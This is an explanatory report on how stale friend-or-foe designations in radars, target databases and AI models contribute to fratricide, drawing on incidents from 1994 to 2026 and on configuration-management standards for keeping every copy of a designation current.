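# Keeping military and security AI systems correct when friend and foe designations change

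## What friend and foe designations are and how they go out of date

A friend or foe designation is a recorded judgement that a country, group, unit, person, object or place is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. Armed forces and security agencies now store these judgements in the signal libraries of radars and jammers, in target databases and watchlists, and in the trained parameters of AI models. A stored designation goes out of date when the situation changes and nobody updates the record. Outdated entries are hard to spot because they were correct when they were recorded and don't look damaged.

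A stale designation can lead to two kinds of accident: fratricide, in which a force attacks its own or allied forces, and strikes on places that are no longer military. The shootdowns over Kuwait were fratricide, and the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, hit a place that was no longer military.

### Type, allegiance and permission to attack

Any decision to shoot at something depends on three separate questions: what it is, whose side its user is on, and whether anyone may attack it. Suppose an air-defence battery guards a northern border, and its library marks one model of fighter as hostile because only the northern neighbour flies it. The neighbour's government then falls, and the new one joins the battery's alliance by treaty. The fighters are still the same type, with the same engines and radars, but their allegiance has reversed. Permission to fire on them ends only when a commander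 withdraws the order that gave it, which may happen before the treaty or weeks after it. If the library holds only the label "hostile fighter", it combines all three answers, and nobody can correct one of them separately.

US doctrine separates identifying a contact from deciding to fire on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) sets out three authorities. Identification authority covers labelling a contact. Commit authority allows a unit to prepare to engage, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept. Engagement authority allows it to fire. A commander may delegate commit authority to tactical units but keep engagement authority at a higher level, to prevent a junior command from escalating. Even when one unit holds both, engaging is still a separate decision. The doctrine calls the whole process combat identification, which it defines as characterising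 a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage. That definition has been stable; according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, the 2023 edition of the joint doctrine changed "attaining" to "achieving" in it.

Automation can blur these distinctions. Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system can assign identities without a person in the loop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this saves time and labour in a crowded sky, but warn that it can also cause friendly fire, attacks on civilians or "inadvertent protection for the enemy". For example, a former ally's aircraft can fly through the defence if the system still marks them as friendly.

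### The identity categories

Military displays show each detected object as a track, which is a series of positions over time, and assign it an identity. The identity categories below come from MIL-STD-2525D, the 2014 edition of the US military symbol standard, which takes their definitions from a NATO agreement.

| Identity | Meaning | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification | Yellow |
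| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but could not identify it | Yellow |
| Friend | The track belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
| Neutral | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality suggest that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile | Red |
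| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | Red |

The standard adds that "hostile", its gravest label, does not necessarily imply clearance to engage. The picture in the middle of a symbol shows what the thing is, and the frame around it shows its allegiance. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) has since replaced this edition.

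Political changes affect some of these definitions more than others. "Friend" depends entirely on belonging to a nation or group recognised as friendly, and a coup or a treaty can change that overnight. "Hostile" can depend on behaviour, which an observer can check at the time. It can also depend on origin, which is partly political, because taking off from a particular airfield counts against an aircraft only while the airfield's owner is an enemy.

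Operators assign a label in several ways. Positive identification uses physical evidence such as a visual sighting, an electronic signature or a coded reply. Procedural identification depends on whether an aircraft follows the airspace rules. An aircraft that keeps to its assigned route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Crews can also extend the identity of one aircraft to others flying in formation with it, which saves time but also applies any mistake about the first aircraft to the others.

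### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a coded radio question and reply. A battery, ship or aircraft transmits the question. If a friendly craft has a transponder with the right code, the transponder replies, and the system marks the track as friendly. The method depends on the target's cooperation. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress after the Persian Gulf War, states that a reply is positive evidence of a friend, but the lack of one is not positive evidence of an enemy. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with out-of-date codes, and a neutral craft or a new ally may not have a compatible transponder.

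Silence can be weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 friendly aircraft and one enemy are in the air, 95 per cent of the friendly aircraft answer correctly, and the enemy never does. Six aircraft are then silent, five of them friendly, so a silent aircraft has a one in six chance of being the enemy. If a new ally joins with 20 aircraft that lack compatible equipment, 26 aircraft are silent and the chance drops to one in 26, or just under 4 per cent. A crew that still treats silence as it did before the ally joined is relying on an outdated assumption, even though every transponder works as well as before and no library entry is wrong.

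For this reason the Office of Technology Assessment treated IFF as a way to separate friends from unknowns, and left it to other techniques to find the enemies among the unknowns. Many of those techniques recognise a type of weapon or platform. During the Cold War that was nearly as good as recognising a side, since it was clear which side had which weapons. The office expected identification to become harder because enemies and allies may own the same hardware, and because identification equipment is harder to share in hastily formed alliances.

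Labelling an aircraft "unknown" can also be unsafe, because the consequences depend on the local rule. The same study contrasted two such rules. Fighters defending an aircraft carrier in wartime assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could prove itself friendly or at least harmless, since a single attacker could do enormous damage. Fighters defending a wide area with several layers of defence behind them assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until some evidence showed otherwise. The risk to an ally missing from the library therefore depends heavily on where it flies.

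### Attack on status and attack on conduct

Rules of engagement are the orders that say when, where and against whom a force may fight. They allow attacks based either on people's conduct or on their status as members of a hostile force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army legal reference, defines a declared hostile force as any civilian, paramilitary or military force, or terrorists, that the appropriate US authority has declared hostile. US units may then attack its members based on status alone, without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. In a training example in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), an unarmed enemy soldier who only stares is a lawful target because he belongs to a hostile force.

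Without such a declaration, US forces may use force only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. The handbook defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property, including force that impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and troops at any level may assess whether force is imminent from the facts known to them at the time.

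Attacking people for their status depends far more on up-to-date records than attacking them for their conduct. If the staring soldier's army makes peace but a weapon's files still list it as hostile, he remains a target, and he can do nothing short of surrendering to change that. Under a conduct rule, staying still protects him. But old beliefs can also affect how people apply conduct rules, because they have to infer intent. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that air-defence crews in exercises who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to. A crew that has spent years treating a country's jets as enemies may well show a similar bias when one of them makes an ambiguous turn towards its position.

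Allies can also agree on who the enemy is and still differ on when they may shoot. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base self-defence on domestic law, which can limit their soldiers' response to ambiguous or indirect threats. Gaston also found that in Afghanistan, policy or tactical restrictions often prevented troops from using the rules on hostile act and intent. A coalition that shares one list of friends and enemies therefore still needs separate permissions for each member.

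### The systems that store designations

Air-defence systems store identification criteria, IFF codes and the current identity of each track, often in a logic tree that sorts contacts into friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, store a description of what they may strike and usually the area and time in which they may do so. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* notes that US policy requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, so the stored description is tied to orders that can change after launch. Electronic warfare equipment stores mission data, a loadable file that links the signals of known radars and radios to a name and a response such as jamming. Watchlist screening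 systems store names, aliases, birth dates and sometimes fingerprints or face images, with the reason for each listing. Cyber defence software stores the network addresses, file signatures and accounts that it should block or trust, often with a note of the group or state behind them.

Targeting decision-support systems propose, rank or check options for a person who decides, and they store or draw on the widest mix of data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists geographic information, communications, biometric data, audio signals and satellite imagery among their inputs. It also distinguishes older systems, whose fixed rules always turn the same input into the same output, from newer ones that learn patterns from large volumes of data. An engineer can correct a rule-based system by finding and changing the rule that classifies a militia as hostile.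 In a learned system, that classification may be spread across many parameters, with no single entry to edit. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) raises the legal objection that such systems forecast from past behaviour, whereas under the law of war a target's legitimacy depends on the circumstances at the time of attack. This objection is strongest just after an allegiance has changed, because past behaviour is then the least reliable guide.

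### What changes a designation

War and peace mainly change whether there is permission to attack a force, by starting or ending a declaration that it is hostile. A coup can split an army into sides that have the same uniforms, vehicles and radios. A new alliance turns strangers or rivals into friends without changing their equipment. Finland's forces, for example, kept their aircraft and guns when they became NATO forces in April 2023. A delisting removes a group from a list of enemies or terrorists, as the United States did in July 2025 for Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that had led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad seven months earlier.

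Because equipment can be sold or captured, its type is not a reliable sign of which side is using it. Iran kept flying American-built F-14 fighters after its 1979 revolution turned it from a US ally into an adversary, and the Taliban took over large stocks of US-supplied vehicles and weapons in 2021. Sites can also change use, as when a barracks becomes a clinic or school, or a factory starts making weapons.

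These events differ in how much warning they give. A treaty or a delisting has a date and a document, so the staff who maintain a library can prepare the new version in advance. But nobody announces that a truck has changed hands or that a barracks now holds classrooms, so the old entry looks correct until someone notices the change.

### Four ways to be wrong afterwards

After any of these changes, a system can fail in four ways, and each needs a different repair. The battery on the northern border can again serve as an example, on the day after its neighbour becomes an ally.

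When a neighbouring country joins an alliance, the system's identification library may still mark its fighter aircraft as hostile until someone rewrites the entry. If the country leaves the alliance and the entry isn't updated, the system could mistake an attacking fighter for a friendly one.

The entry may be missing. The neighbour also flies a reconnaissance drone that no one added to the library, so the drone appears as unknown and its safety depends on the local rule for unknowns. Someone has to collect the drone's signature and create a record, since there is no old entry to rewrite.

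A correct entry may exist but not be loaded. For example, headquarters may finish a new library on Tuesday while a battery is still running Monday's. The master copy will look correct, so the fault will be found only if someone checks which version the battery is running.

Finally, the entry may be right but the rule that uses it wrong. The battery's library now lists the fighter jet as friendly, but an old airspace rule still classes anything that crosses the northern border outside an approved corridor as hostile, and the new ally's pilots have never seen the corridor map. Learned systems can fail in a similar way by generalising too far. Viveros Álvarez gives an example in which fighters unlawfully use one school bus or ambulance, and a system might then treat all school buses and ambulances as legitimate targets. The system's record of that one vehicle would be accurate, and changing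 it would not protect the others.

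## What fratricide cases show about where identification fails

The four failures above all involve stored entries, loaded versions or the rules that use them. Official inquiries into shootdowns have found some of these failures, but more often they found that somebody nearby knew the aircraft was friendly and the information did not reach the person who fired.

### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

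After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters entered this no-fly zone to check that it was clear. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were already inside it, carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives. The F-15s shot down both and killed all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, corrected the Air Force's accident inquiry on an important point about the identification friend or foe (IFF) codes.

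The aircraft could identify themselves in several IFF modes. Mode I was a general signal with 32 possible codes, Mode II was specific to each aircraft, and Mode IV was encrypted. The coalition had assigned one Mode I code for use inside the no-fly zone and another for use outside it. The helicopters were sending the outside code, while the F-15s had their equipment set to the inside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely flew in the zone on the outside code and that nobody had told them this was wrong. The president of the accident board concluded that the mismatch explained why the fighters received no Mode I reply.

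GAO disagreed. An Air Force task force had reviewed the settings the lead pilot described in his testimony and found that, on some of his attempts, the equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The helicopters' Mode II codes were correct. Mode IV, the encrypted mode, should have been a further safeguard. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive Mode IV contact, but he later testified that it lasted only a second and attributed it to a system fault. Neither the board nor GAO could explain why the fighters got no lasting Mode IV reply.

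Meanwhile an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters. The replies were intermittent at first, starting about seven minutes before the shootdown, and later continuous for two minutes. After that, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. The AWACS crew also knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, but when the F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, nobody told them about the helicopters. The day's flight schedule listed "as required" instead of times for the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters because they were on a different radio frequency.

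Without an electronic answer, the pilots had to identify the helicopters by eye. Each made one pass. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and the wingman for two or three, at speeds and distances that made the markings hard to see. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks, which carried fuel tanks on side-mounted wings, for Hinds, attack helicopters that Iraq flew. He told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, although they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

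As another safeguard, the airspace order required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to a particular officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. The pilots did not contact him. He had heard them talking but testified that he had no idea they would fire so quickly.

The next day, commanders began making changes, most of which gave pilots information that somebody else already had. They added helicopter flight times to the schedule, required spoken confirmation before each aircraft entered the zone that its Mode IV worked, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades.

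### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003 local time (22 March by the military's standard clock), in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Such a missile would have been attacking the battery itself, so the battery's crew fired under their self-defence rules.

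The mistake started with the Patriot system's stored criteria for enemy missiles, not with an incorrect list of friendly countries or aircraft. The system classified objects by characteristics such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. The Tornado, a friendly jet, met them as it descended to land. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

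IFF should have corrected the mistake, but the Tornado did not reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which seemed to its crew to be working normally. Parts of the battery's communications system were also still in transit to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal noted in another article, so the battery had to operate in what the military calls autonomous mode, with no link to higher command or to other units' information. The term does not mean that the machine decides to fire, and in this case the battery's crew made that decision.

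The UK Ministry of Defence listed the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and IFF procedures as further contributory factors. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that a separate investigation by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If that is right, better discipline in the battery would not have saved the Tornado, because the procedures allowed the crew to fire.

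On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor combat identification and the inability to combine Patriot radar data with data from other sensors.

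Fox News reported from the panel's summary that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft. Two out of 11 is 18 per cent, the same share of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable in its study. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot bombed a Patriot radar in response.

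The Army already knew about the problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region "remains too low". The briefing advised crews to operate the system manually and avoid isolating batteries from one another. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board panel as puzzled that the deficiency never received enough support for "a robust fix". In September 2016, 13 years after the shootdowns, the Army began operational testing of an upgrade meant to improve combat identification and IFF and to reduce false tracks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

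### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, while Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the ships with drones and missiles, the cruiser's crew fired on two of the carrier's jets. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two crew members ejected. Another passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times (2025), which drew on the Navy's investigation.

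Navy investigators found that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., some two hours before the shooting. The ship's IFF system had also been failing intermittently for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of symptoms, which included out-of-date returns and a failure to match IFF data with tracks from other sensors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a shift had just changed and that the new operators did not know IFF was not working.

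Planning had also gone wrong, as the air wing's plan for defending the ships had not reached every unit. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned strike jets to intercept drones, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown", a dangerous label near a carrier in wartime, and the crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

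Other sensors were of little help. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and it restored full coverage only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. After somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer supervising the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. They also noted that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The War Zone reported that a related fault in how IFF worked with the Aegis combat system also affected other types of ship, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. A replacement cruiser with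 the same software might have had the same fault.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Investigators have not yet publicly explained the two most recent cases. On 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

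Many observers at first took "air defences" to mean ground-based missiles. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. The War Zone (2026) could not confirm this independently but found it consistent with the visible damage and the crews' survival. The report may not conflict with the "air defences" account, since a fighter sent up to stop drones is also part of a country's air defences. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire, which supports the finding of fratricide but does not explain how it happened.

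The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of aircraft have IFF, so if the report about the F/A-18 is correct, either the codes were wrong or some equipment failed. Standard Western procedure also requires a pilot to identify a target by eye if other methods fail. At least two safeguards would therefore have failed, as they did over Iraq in 1994.

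On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was recovered in good condition. Two days later, in a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation is under way. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Officials have not named the other aircraft or disclosed whether it fired (Frank, 2026, *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*).

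The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" as its term for attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces. He argued that there was nothing friendly about such attacks and that troops deserved accurate terms. But in ordinary English the new phrase also fits a strike on the wrong building, so anyone searching accident records for patterns will need to know which meaning the writer intended.

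### Tower 22 and the opposite error

An identification system can also fail by letting an enemy through. On 28 January 2024 a militia drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported officials' preliminary view that the defenders may have mistaken the militia drone for an American one returning to the base at the same time. That would have been a false "friend" label, the opposite error from the shootdowns.

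The Army's later investigation instead blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess" the unidentified aircraft. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a heavily redacted copy, reported that the object had appeared on the screen as unknown at about 5:31 a.m., while the watch team and a powerful camera followed the American drone as it landed. Troops told investigators that they had not seen a drone, only two objects they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. Nobody ordered the base to take cover, and the drone struck four minutes later.

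The returning drone mattered mainly as a distraction, and the attackers may have timed their strike to coincide with it. The crew were exhausted and unsure who was in charge, and their radar could not classify an object as a drone. About 90 minutes earlier, they had received a warning that militias were discussing an attack. Even if the crew had identified the attacking drone, they would have had few options, because the base had only electronic jamming against drones. Four months earlier, the regional Army command had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down. A prompt warning could still have sent people to the bunkers.

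### How many cases a perfect list would have prevented

Investigators have explained five of these seven cases, and none of the five would have been prevented by giving every crew and weapon a complete, current list of friendly and hostile countries, units and equipment. The F-15 pilots knew that American helicopters were friendly, the Patriot crews knew that British and American jets were, and Gettysburg's crew knew that the carrier's aircraft were. At Tower 22, a list could not have made the watch team look at the unknown object. The causes of the two 2026 cases are not public, but a wrong list seems unlikely there too, because Kuwait was a long-standing American partner and the F-16 case involved two US aircraft.

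The count changes a little if "list" includes all the data systems use for identification. Narrower missile criteria might well have saved the Tornado, which is the clearest example of a data update that could have prevented a death. Matching Mode I codes would have removed one fault from the 1994 case, but GAO's analysis suggests they would not have been enough. A software fix might have given Gettysburg's crew reliable IFF returns, but they would still have had to notice the other warning signs.

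These cases offer little evidence of how dangerous a stale entry is after a coup or a change of alliance, because nobody's allegiance had just changed. In every shootdown, the shooters and the people they hit had been on the same side for years, and the militia that attacked Tower 22 was already an enemy. The cases do show that a correct entry is only one of several safeguards. In at least three cases, information that could have prevented the shot was already available: on the AWACS in 1994, elsewhere in the coalition when the Tornado was returning, and on the carrier in 2024. The safety of a building such as a school depends far more on what the target file contains, because a building cannot answer an IFF query or call on the radio.

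### Whether AI would repeat these errors faster

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, argues that AI would make such errors spread. Ruzic imagines a model labelling a Soviet-designed T-72 tank operated by coalition troops as hostile, with 89 per cent confidence, because similar tanks in its training data belonged to enemies. He writes that the 2003 failure was in one battery's identification system, but an AI failure would recur on every machine running the same model. His AI cases are hypothetical, and he cites no shootdown caused by a learned model.

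The history supports part of this argument, but the problem is older than Ruzic suggests. The Tornado met generic Patriot criteria for classifying a target as a missile, and Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft within two weeks. Gettysburg's IFF problem also affected other ships. Software can therefore repeat an error across a force without machine learning. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, includes the Tornado case, although people had programmed the criteria that the Patriot applied.

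Shared models could also weaken the common safeguard of asking for a second opinion. Suppose one station's classifier wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile. If a second station's classifier has the same error rate but errs independently, and both must agree before anyone fires, the chance that both are wrong about the same friendly aircraft is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if both stations run the same model on similar data, they will usually mislabel the same aircraft, and the chance that both are wrong stays close to one in 100. Crews who see the two systems agree might then trust the result more than they should.

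The evidence on speed is weaker. Ruzic warns that an AI system's misclassification could spread before anyone had time to stop it, but people also make hasty decisions without AI. The F-15 pilots in 1994 chose to fire after passes lasting a few seconds, although the helicopters posed no threat to them and officials later told GAO that there was no need to hurry. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the Tornado's misclassification and its destruction, which could have been long enough for another unit to correct the mistake if the battery had been connected to one.

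The Kuwait case does not yet count as evidence of an AI failure. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treats the loss of the F-15Es as a warning about AI in weapons, but it offers no evidence that AI played any part. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire the missiles, the decision may have been entirely human.

A good reply to Ruzic's argument is that better sensing and data-sharing could prevent many of these errors. Software that automatically passed the AWACS's friendly returns to the F-15s would have contradicted the lead pilot's guess. A connected Patriot battery could have checked its supposed missile against other radars and flight plans. At Tower 22, a system that recognised drones could have sounded an alarm even if the landing distracted the staff. These tasks suit AI well because they involve comparing many streams of data and detecting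 conflicts while people are busy with something else.

The Gettysburg case shows the limit of that reply. The ship already had a data network and automated identification, and its crew believed both were working. More data sharing would have helped only if the system had also shown clearly that its IFF data was unreliable. Ruzic similarly proposes that AI displays show when each sensor was last updated and which signatures nobody has verified. He also wants commanders to have clear authority to switch a model off and return to manual procedures. Both proposals make sense whether or not the software learns.

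Judging by these cases, AI seems most likely to reduce fratricide when it adds evidence the shooter lacks, such as another radar's track or a friendly unit's reported position. It is most likely to repeat old errors when it applies one stored assumption everywhere and removes the person or independent sensor that might have caught the mistake. The same program could do both, so a force would need to measure the result for each system.

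### Failures and the controls that would have caught them

The choice of controls below is a judgement based on the findings above. Several cases had more than one failure, so the table gives the control that would most likely have prevented each incident.

| Case | What failed | Control most likely to have caught it | Would a perfect list have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, Iraq, 1994 | Visual misidentification; AWACS crew did not pass on what they knew; mismatched Mode I codes and an unexplained lack of IFF replies | Mandatory check with the AWACS before firing, with helicopter flights on the schedule | No |
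| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad; suspected IFF power failure; battery cut off from other units | Criteria fitted to Iraq's known weapons, and a working link to other units | No, but better threat data might have |
| US Navy F/A-18C, 2003 | Weak combat identification; too much reliance on automation; no combined sensor data | Operator check against other sensors before firing | No |
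| US Navy F/A-18F, Red Sea, 2024 | Faulty IFF that the watch did not know about; false belief that all jets had landed | Fault report at shift change, and a count of aircraft still in the air | No |
| Three F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | Fratricide established; cause not public | Not yet known; visual identification if a fighter fired | Unlikely |
| F-16, near Hormuz, 2026 | "Incorrect targeting" by a US aircraft, on a preliminary assessment | Not yet known | Unlikely |
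| Tower 22, Jordan, 2024 | Nobody assessed an unknown track; radar could not classify drones | Automatic alarm for unknown tracks, with a standing order to take cover | No |

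## Listing every place where a designation is stored

Before a force can correct an outdated designation, it has to find every copy. The same designation for one country's fighter jet may be stored in a radar's library, a map, a simulator and an ally's computer, each with a different owner. Engineers call this kind of record-keeping configuration management. It developed in defence manufacturing, where a builder has to know which version of each part is in which aircraft.

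### The five steps of configuration management

The two main civilian standards, SAE International's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019) and ISO's *Quality management* (2017), both divide configuration management into five functions. The air-defence battery on the northern border, where the neighbouring country has just become an ally, illustrates each function.

In the planning step, staff decide who is responsible and who may approve a change. In the identification step, they choose the configuration items, which are the hardware, software or data that nobody may change informally. Each item receives a name and version number. The battery's items might include its identification library, its airspace rules and its IFF keys. The approved versions form a baseline, such as library 14 with rules 6 and the March keys. Under change control, an officer who wants to relabel the neighbour's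 fighter submits a request, and a person with the right authority considers its effect on the other items before approving it. Status accounting is the running record of which version each battery has and which approved changes are still waiting. In the audit, somebody inspects the battery to check whether that record is accurate.

Audits matter more as the number of copies grows. Suppose a designation is stored in 200 places, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of receiving an update. On average two copies will miss it, and the chance that all 200 receive it is about 13 per cent (0.99^200). A force that issues a change order without checking the result should expect at least one copy to be out of date.

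### What the standards cover

The SAE standard applies to any kind of product, and its examples include facilities, software and machine screws. Its principles extend to an organisation's own information, so the standard can cover a threat library. The ISO standard covers products and services, and each organisation selects its own configuration items. ISO confirmed the 2017 edition in 2023 but has marked it for revision, and an ISO working group has drafted a replacement.

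Neither document binds a supplier unless a contract requires it, and this caused trouble for the Pentagon. Gurule and Christensen (2015), in *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, recount that the Pentagon cancelled its own military standard in 2000 after adopting EIA-649. But EIA-649 was only a foundation for requirements, and defence contracts applied it inconsistently. A working group from the armed services and defence agencies then drafted a supplement of "shall" statements, published in 2014.

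The current edition of that supplement, SAE International's *EIA649_1A Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020), applies to hardware and software, and its scope does not mention data. It works through agreements between a buyer and a supplier, so it also does little for a target list that an intelligence staff compiles for its own use.

SAE International's *EIA649-2A Configuration Management Acquisition Requirements for Aeronautics and Space* (2024) covers data most clearly. It extends configuration management to "data that drives mission success" and to data behind technical and business decisions. A no-strike list would fit that description well, but the standard is for aeronautics and space organisations and applies only once they write it into their plans and agreements.

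The US Department of Defense (2020) also publishes a handbook, MIL-HDBK-61B, *Configuration Management Guidance*, which advises programme managers on configuration management over a system's whole life. Both this handbook and its most recent version, 61B(1), are guidance only and may not be cited as requirements.

NATO's *Policy on Configuration Management* (2017) makes configuration management mandatory for the full life of NATO programmes and systems. NATO's *Guidance on Configuration Management* (2022) applies it to capabilities, services and processes as well as products. Neither document is allowed to appear in a contract. For contracts, NATO has *The Core Set of Configuration Management Contractual Requirements* (2017), which requires conformity with ISO 10007 and adds some requirements of NATO's own.

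Most of these documents would let a force treat a designation as a configuration item, but they leave the choice of items to the people running the programme. An office that lists a radar, its software and its manuals could reasonably claim to have followed the documents, even if it recorded the software as one item and never looked at the friend and foe entries inside.

### Where to look

Designations can be stored in at least 11 kinds of place. Countries divide the work differently, so the table lists typical owners. A prompt, in the ninth row, is a set of written instructions to a language model, and a document store is a collection of files the model searches before it answers.

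| Place | Usual owner | How it changes | Sign of a missed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF keys | National communications security agency | Units load new keys on a schedule, or early after a loss | Friendly craft stop answering, or a former ally's craft still answer as friends |
| Emitter libraries | A service's reprogramming centre | Crews load a new mission data file | A warning receiver shows an ally's radar as a threat |
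| Track-identification rules | Air-defence commander; the manufacturer for built-in criteria | New orders, settings or software | Two units give the same track different identities |
| Target and no-strike databases | Intelligence and targeting staff | Analysts edit and review the record | A proposed target list includes a place that the master copy protects |
| Map layers | Mapping agency or headquarters staff | Staff publish a new layer | A tablet in the field shows an old front line or base |
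| Engagement rules in software | Operational commander | Operators enter the new order | The machine permits an attack that the order forbids |
| Model weights | Developer or programme office | Engineers retrain or replace the model | Only tests or odd behaviour reveal it |
| Training labels | Data team or labelling contractor | Staff relabel the examples | A retrained model brings back the old designation |
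| Prompts and document stores | The unit or company that set up the system | Staff edit the text and rebuild the search index | Answers rely on a withdrawn document |
| Training simulators | Training command | Instructors update the scenarios | Crews practise shooting at a new ally's aircraft |
| Partners' copies | Allied force or contractor | The partner follows its own procedure | Allies' displays disagree about the same contact |

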